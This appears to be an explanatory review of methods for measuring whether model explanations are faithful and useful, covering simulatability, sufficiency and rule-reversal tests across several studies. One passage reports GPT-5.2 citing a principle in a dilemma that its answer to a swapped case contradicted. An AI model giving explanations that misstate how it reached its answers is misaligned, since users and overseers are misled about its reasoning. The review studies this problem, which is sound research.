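The explanation for the question about the Spanish-speaking North American country with great coffee says that Mexico is one of the largest coffee producers. A model that has learned to choose whichever option appears after the word "because" would answer "mexico", and the explanation would get credit for one more right answer. The explanation is sound, but this model's choice doesn't depend on coffee production. It would give the same answer if the text said that Mexico bans coffee. Another model might combine the fact about coffee with the question and also answer "mexico". Both answers add the same amount to the score, so accuracy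 doesn't show which model used the fact.

### Correct labels and a model's own answers

To learn about a particular model, researchers can change what they try to predict. Simulatability uses the model's own outputs as the target, including its mistakes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* computes it by training two further models to imitate the first one, one with explanations and one without. If Y′ stands for the first model's outputs, then

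simulatability = (agreement with Y′, with explanations) − (agreement with Y′, without explanations).

TREU uses the correct labels in place of Y′, as does the "rationale quality" score that Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) used with T5 in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. Their score is calculated the same way as the train-and-test change, and it gave similar results for human explanations: 7.8 points on e-SNLI, 21.3 on CoS-E v1.0 and 19.1 on v1.11. The two targets are easy to confuse. Wiegreffe and her co-authors thank a colleague for spotting that they had misused the term "simulatability", a mistake they have since corrected.

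An example from CoS-E shows how far the targets can diverge. The question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The correct label is "have fun", and the human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Suppose a model, M, answers "tasty". A second model, which has to predict the answer, predicts "tasty" from the question alone but "have fun" when it is also given the explanation.

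| What the second model has to predict | Question alone | With the explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct label, "have fun" | Wrong | Right | +1 |
| M's answer, "tasty" | Right | Wrong | −1 |

The same explanation helps with the task but makes M harder to predict. If an explanation described M accurately, perhaps by saying that it associates hamburgers with taste, the second model would still answer "tasty" and the explanation would get no credit on the first row.

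When Wiegreffe and colleagues trained T5 to write a label and an explanation together, its explanations lowered accuracy on the correct labels by 6.2 points on CoS-E v1.0. Some of them presumably supported wrong answers that T5 had given. The rationale quality score is based on correct labels, so it penalises such explanations even if they fit T5's answers, which may be part of why T5 scored badly.

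When a model answers a question correctly, its answer is the same as the correct label, so only its mistakes can be used to tell whether a predictor knows the model or just the task. This is a problem for measuring simulatability with human explanations. In the main experiment by Yao and colleagues, T5 got 90.7% of e-SNLI right without explanations. A predictor that read the correct label off every human explanation would match T5's answers 90.7% of the time without learning anything about T5. On ECQA, where T5 got 57.2% right, the same method would match only 57.2% of its answers.

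### Predicting a model from its own explanations

Several studies in 2026 used a model's own outputs as the target. All tested explanations that models wrote or automatic methods produced, so only the studies' methods are relevant to human explanations.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models short descriptions built from real records, such as a patient's symptoms or an employee's job, and had each model answer a yes/no question and explain its answer. Five other models then predicted how each model would answer about a similar record that differed in one or two details. The predictors always saw the original answer, but saw the explanation in only one of two conditions. An explanation that only repeats the original answer helps little, because the predictors already have that answer and it may change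 with the new record.

The team reports both raw gains and normalised gains, which are the predictors' gains as a share of headroom. Across 7,000 pairs of records, explanations from every model helped, with raw gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The gains varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

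Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same original answer. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation | Share of gain that remains |
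|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

A model's own explanations were better than another model's in every family, and the team takes this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But around nine-tenths of the gain remained with another model's explanations, so most of it came from information that another model could supply. Even the remaining tenth may not come from a model observing its own reasoning. The same training shapes a model's answers and its explanations, so both could favour the same details even if the explanations don't describe how the model reached its answers.

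Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior. But an explanation that improves predictions isn't necessarily faithful, because it can do so without describing the process behind the answer.

### What people gained

In January, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, with both people and models as predictors. They used StrategyQA questions and produced follow-up questions in seven ways, such as replacing a term or adding a fact. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15.

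Explanations barely helped people predict GPT-4's follow-up answers. Twenty-eight participants were correct 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a gain of about 15 correct predictions out of 700. The difference has a standard error of about 2.6 points if the two accuracies are independent. But the participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

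Part of the contrast may come from the scoring. The model judges first decided whether they could infer an answer, whereas people always had to guess. Without explanations, the weaker judge's accuracy on one type of follow-up was 40.5%, below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of its gain may come from answering more often. The model judges also agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for human readers in this task.

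Participants' comments show how an explanation can mislead. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where an explanation is persuasive but doesn't determine the model's next answer. They say they do not claim the explanations are faithful.

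In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June, the same researchers (Hong and Roth, 2026) had models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They then gave the models' step-by-step reasoning to GPT-5 mini, which predicted the models' answers to other questions about the same passages. Reasoning from Llama 3 raised exact matches with Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and with other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information about the particular model, much as the February swap suggests.

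### Predictors that solve the task themselves

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September, gives reasons to distrust scores of this kind. In its experiments, one model classifies texts, for example film reviews as positive or negative. A second model, the simulator, receives some of these texts with the first model's labels and explanations of those labels, then predicts how the first model will label new texts. The explanations are highlighted words, model-written rationales, or lists of words describing concepts inside the first model.

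The researchers chose the test texts so that the first model had labelled half of them wrongly. A simulator that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%. Simulators scored above 70% on several datasets when they had only a task description and the class names, with no examples or explanations. To reach 70%, a simulator has to match at least 40% of the first model's mistakes. The same ambiguous texts probably mislead both models.

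Explanations added little to this. Three of the four simulators showed small gains, and the fourth showed the reverse pattern. In one comparison, the word list for the class "dentist" contained "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" under one method and "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" under another, yet both methods averaged 71.2% on that group of professions. Telling the simulator that its job was to imitate another model generally lowered its score.

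An earlier remedy was to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator would need the explanations. The researchers tested this with a baseline that "explained" each class only by giving its real name. For example, its explanation of Class_0 was "surgeon", with nothing about how the first model recognises surgeons. This baseline beat every genuine method. Hiding the names had replaced one shortcut with another, because any text that revealed them could now raise the score.

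These findings do not establish that simulators ignore explanations. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, and their training data probably included many of the tasks. Explanations helped most clearly when simulators sorted comments by similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, which was harder to do without help.

That last result helps reconcile the September and February studies. In February, Mayne and colleagues asked how a model's answer would change after a small change to a record, which a predictor can't work out from subject knowledge alone. The September tasks were mostly easy to solve directly, and the new texts came without explanations. Explanations may well help a predictor mainly when it can't do the task alone. The studies conflict more over what a gain means. Mayne and colleagues read it as evidence about a model's criteria,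 but the September baseline shows that a text with no information about those criteria can score highest. The swap between model families partly answers this objection, but leaves only a small gain that is specific to the model.

### Sufficiency

Another common measure asks how well an explanation alone reproduces the prediction that a model makes from the full input. Researchers call this *sufficiency* and mostly apply it to highlighted words, because they can delete everything else and run the model again. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* defines it as

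sufficiency = p(label | full text) − p(label | highlighted words only).

A value near zero means that the highlighted words are enough. Other researchers reverse the scale, so that 1 is the best score. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, use

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ | full text) − p(ŷ | highlighted words only)),

where ŷ is the label that the model predicts from the full text. If a model gives its predicted label a probability of 0.9 from the full text and 0.7 from the highlights, the first formula gives 0.2 and the second gives 0.8.

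A free-text explanation isn't part of the input, so the nearest equivalent is to compare a model that reads only the explanation with one that also reads the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this with human explanations.

| Dataset | Accuracy, explanation alone | Accuracy, question and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 68.6% | 80.8% |

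They conclude that explanations are not always sufficient for commonsense questions, since the writer of the hamburger explanation expected the reader to have the question too. But the first column is also the basic check for label leakage, and an explanation that only states the answer would count as perfectly sufficient. These models also predict correct labels, so the comparison doesn't show how any model answers without an explanation.

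### Whether sufficiency predicts a gain

Two studies from 2025 tested whether sufficiency predicts which human highlights improve a model, and neither found a reliable link. We would expect one if sufficiency identified useful explanations.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* covers six datasets and four small language models. The researchers trained each model with and without a penalty that directs its attention to the highlighted words. The penalty raised average performance on only six to eight of the 14 task versions, depending on the model. For BERT, more sufficient highlights went with larger gains. The correlation was −0.49 (negative because lower values mean higher sufficiency), but with six data points this could easily be chance. The other models showed weak correlations or none.

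Contrary to expectation, BERT, GPT-Neo and Pythia tended to do better on individual examples whose highlights were least sufficient. The researchers infer that the measure reflects the influence of the surrounding words, and suggest calling it "contextual impact".

The formula may explain some of this pattern. If it uses the correct label, as in the paper's illustration, the value can be large only when the model gives that label a high probability from the full text. A model that gives it a probability of 0.1 can't score above 0.1. Examples with high values therefore tend to be ones the model gets right, whatever the quality of the highlights.

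Metzner and colleagues used cancer pathology reports in which specialists had marked the passages that supported a diagnosis of where the cancer began. They added 96,679 of these passages as extra examples to a training set of 87,252 full reports, and also tried removing the less sufficient passages. The table gives F1 scores averaged over 69 cancer sites, so rare cancers count as much as common ones. The two models differ in how they direct attention.

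| Added to the training reports | Basic model | Model with extra attention mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| All highlighted passages | 0.571 | 0.617 |
| Passages with sufficiency above 0.2 | 0.586 | 0.620 |
| Passages with sufficiency above 0.817 | 0.580 | 0.610 |
| 96,679 more full reports | 0.611 | 0.625 |

A loose filter helped a little and did better than a strict one on both models. With only a few highlights for common cancers, filtering had no consistent effect. Adding full reports worked better than adding highlights in every case, so the team recommends spending money on labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal.

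They also trained models on reports with the highlighted passages removed, an experiment that bears more directly on faithfulness. The basic model's accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 88.5% for full reports, and the other model scored 90.0% either way. Models trained on the highlights alone reached only 80.1% and 78.0%. The models could therefore do almost as well without the text that specialists considered decisive, though that text covers about 4% of a report and other passages may repeat the same information. Metzner and colleagues describe the highlights as plausible to people but not necessarily faithful to a model.

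### Changing the facts and keeping the wording

A more direct test of whether a model uses an explanation's content is to change one fact in it and leave the rest alone. This requires questions whose answers depend on that fact, so the coffee question would be a poor choice. If the explanation called Mexico one of the smallest coffee producers, a careful reader would still answer "mexico", because no other option is a country.

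A better example is the QuaRTz question about whether a box of feathers is lighter or heavier than a box of bricks. Its rule is that denser things are heavier. Changing "heavier" to "lighter" reverses the rule, and three kinds of model would each respond differently.

| How the model answers | Original rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the comparison from the rule | heavier | lighter |
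| Relies on what it already knows | lighter | lighter |
| Applies the rule | lighter | heavier |

Only a model that applies the rule will answer the original question correctly and then change its answer when the rule is reversed. A capable model might reject the reversed rule because it is false, so researchers could use invented materials and state in the question which one is denser. They would also need to test harmless edits of the same size, such as replacing a word with a synonym, to check that the model doesn't change its answer after just any edit. RORA's training copies contain related substitutions, but Jiang and colleagues test with the original explanations.

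When a model writes its own explanations, researchers can also test whether the label and the explanation depend on the same things. Wiegreffe and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to T5's internal representation of the input. On CoS-E v1.0, the labels and explanations broke down at about the same noise level. At moderate noise, T5 still answered "have fun" to the hamburger question and gave a sensible explanation. At a higher level, it no longer gave that answer and wrote "a hamburger is a hamburger". In a second test, they hid the words that most influenced the label and retrained the model. This harmed the explanations more than hiding random words did, and hiding the words that mattered to the explanation also harmed the labels.

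Wiegreffe and colleagues present both results as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could rely on the same input words for its answer and its explanation, yet describe a different process from the one that produced the answer. The tests also can't apply to human explanations, because the model had no part in producing them.

A model could pass the reversed-rule test without connecting density to weight, if it had learned to switch its usual answer whenever a rule contains "lighter". Testing it on rules with new wording and new quantities could expose this. But even if a model applied every rule correctly, that would only show how it answers when given a rule. T5 got about 71% of QuaRTz questions right without a rule, and its behaviour when given one can't show how it reached those answers.
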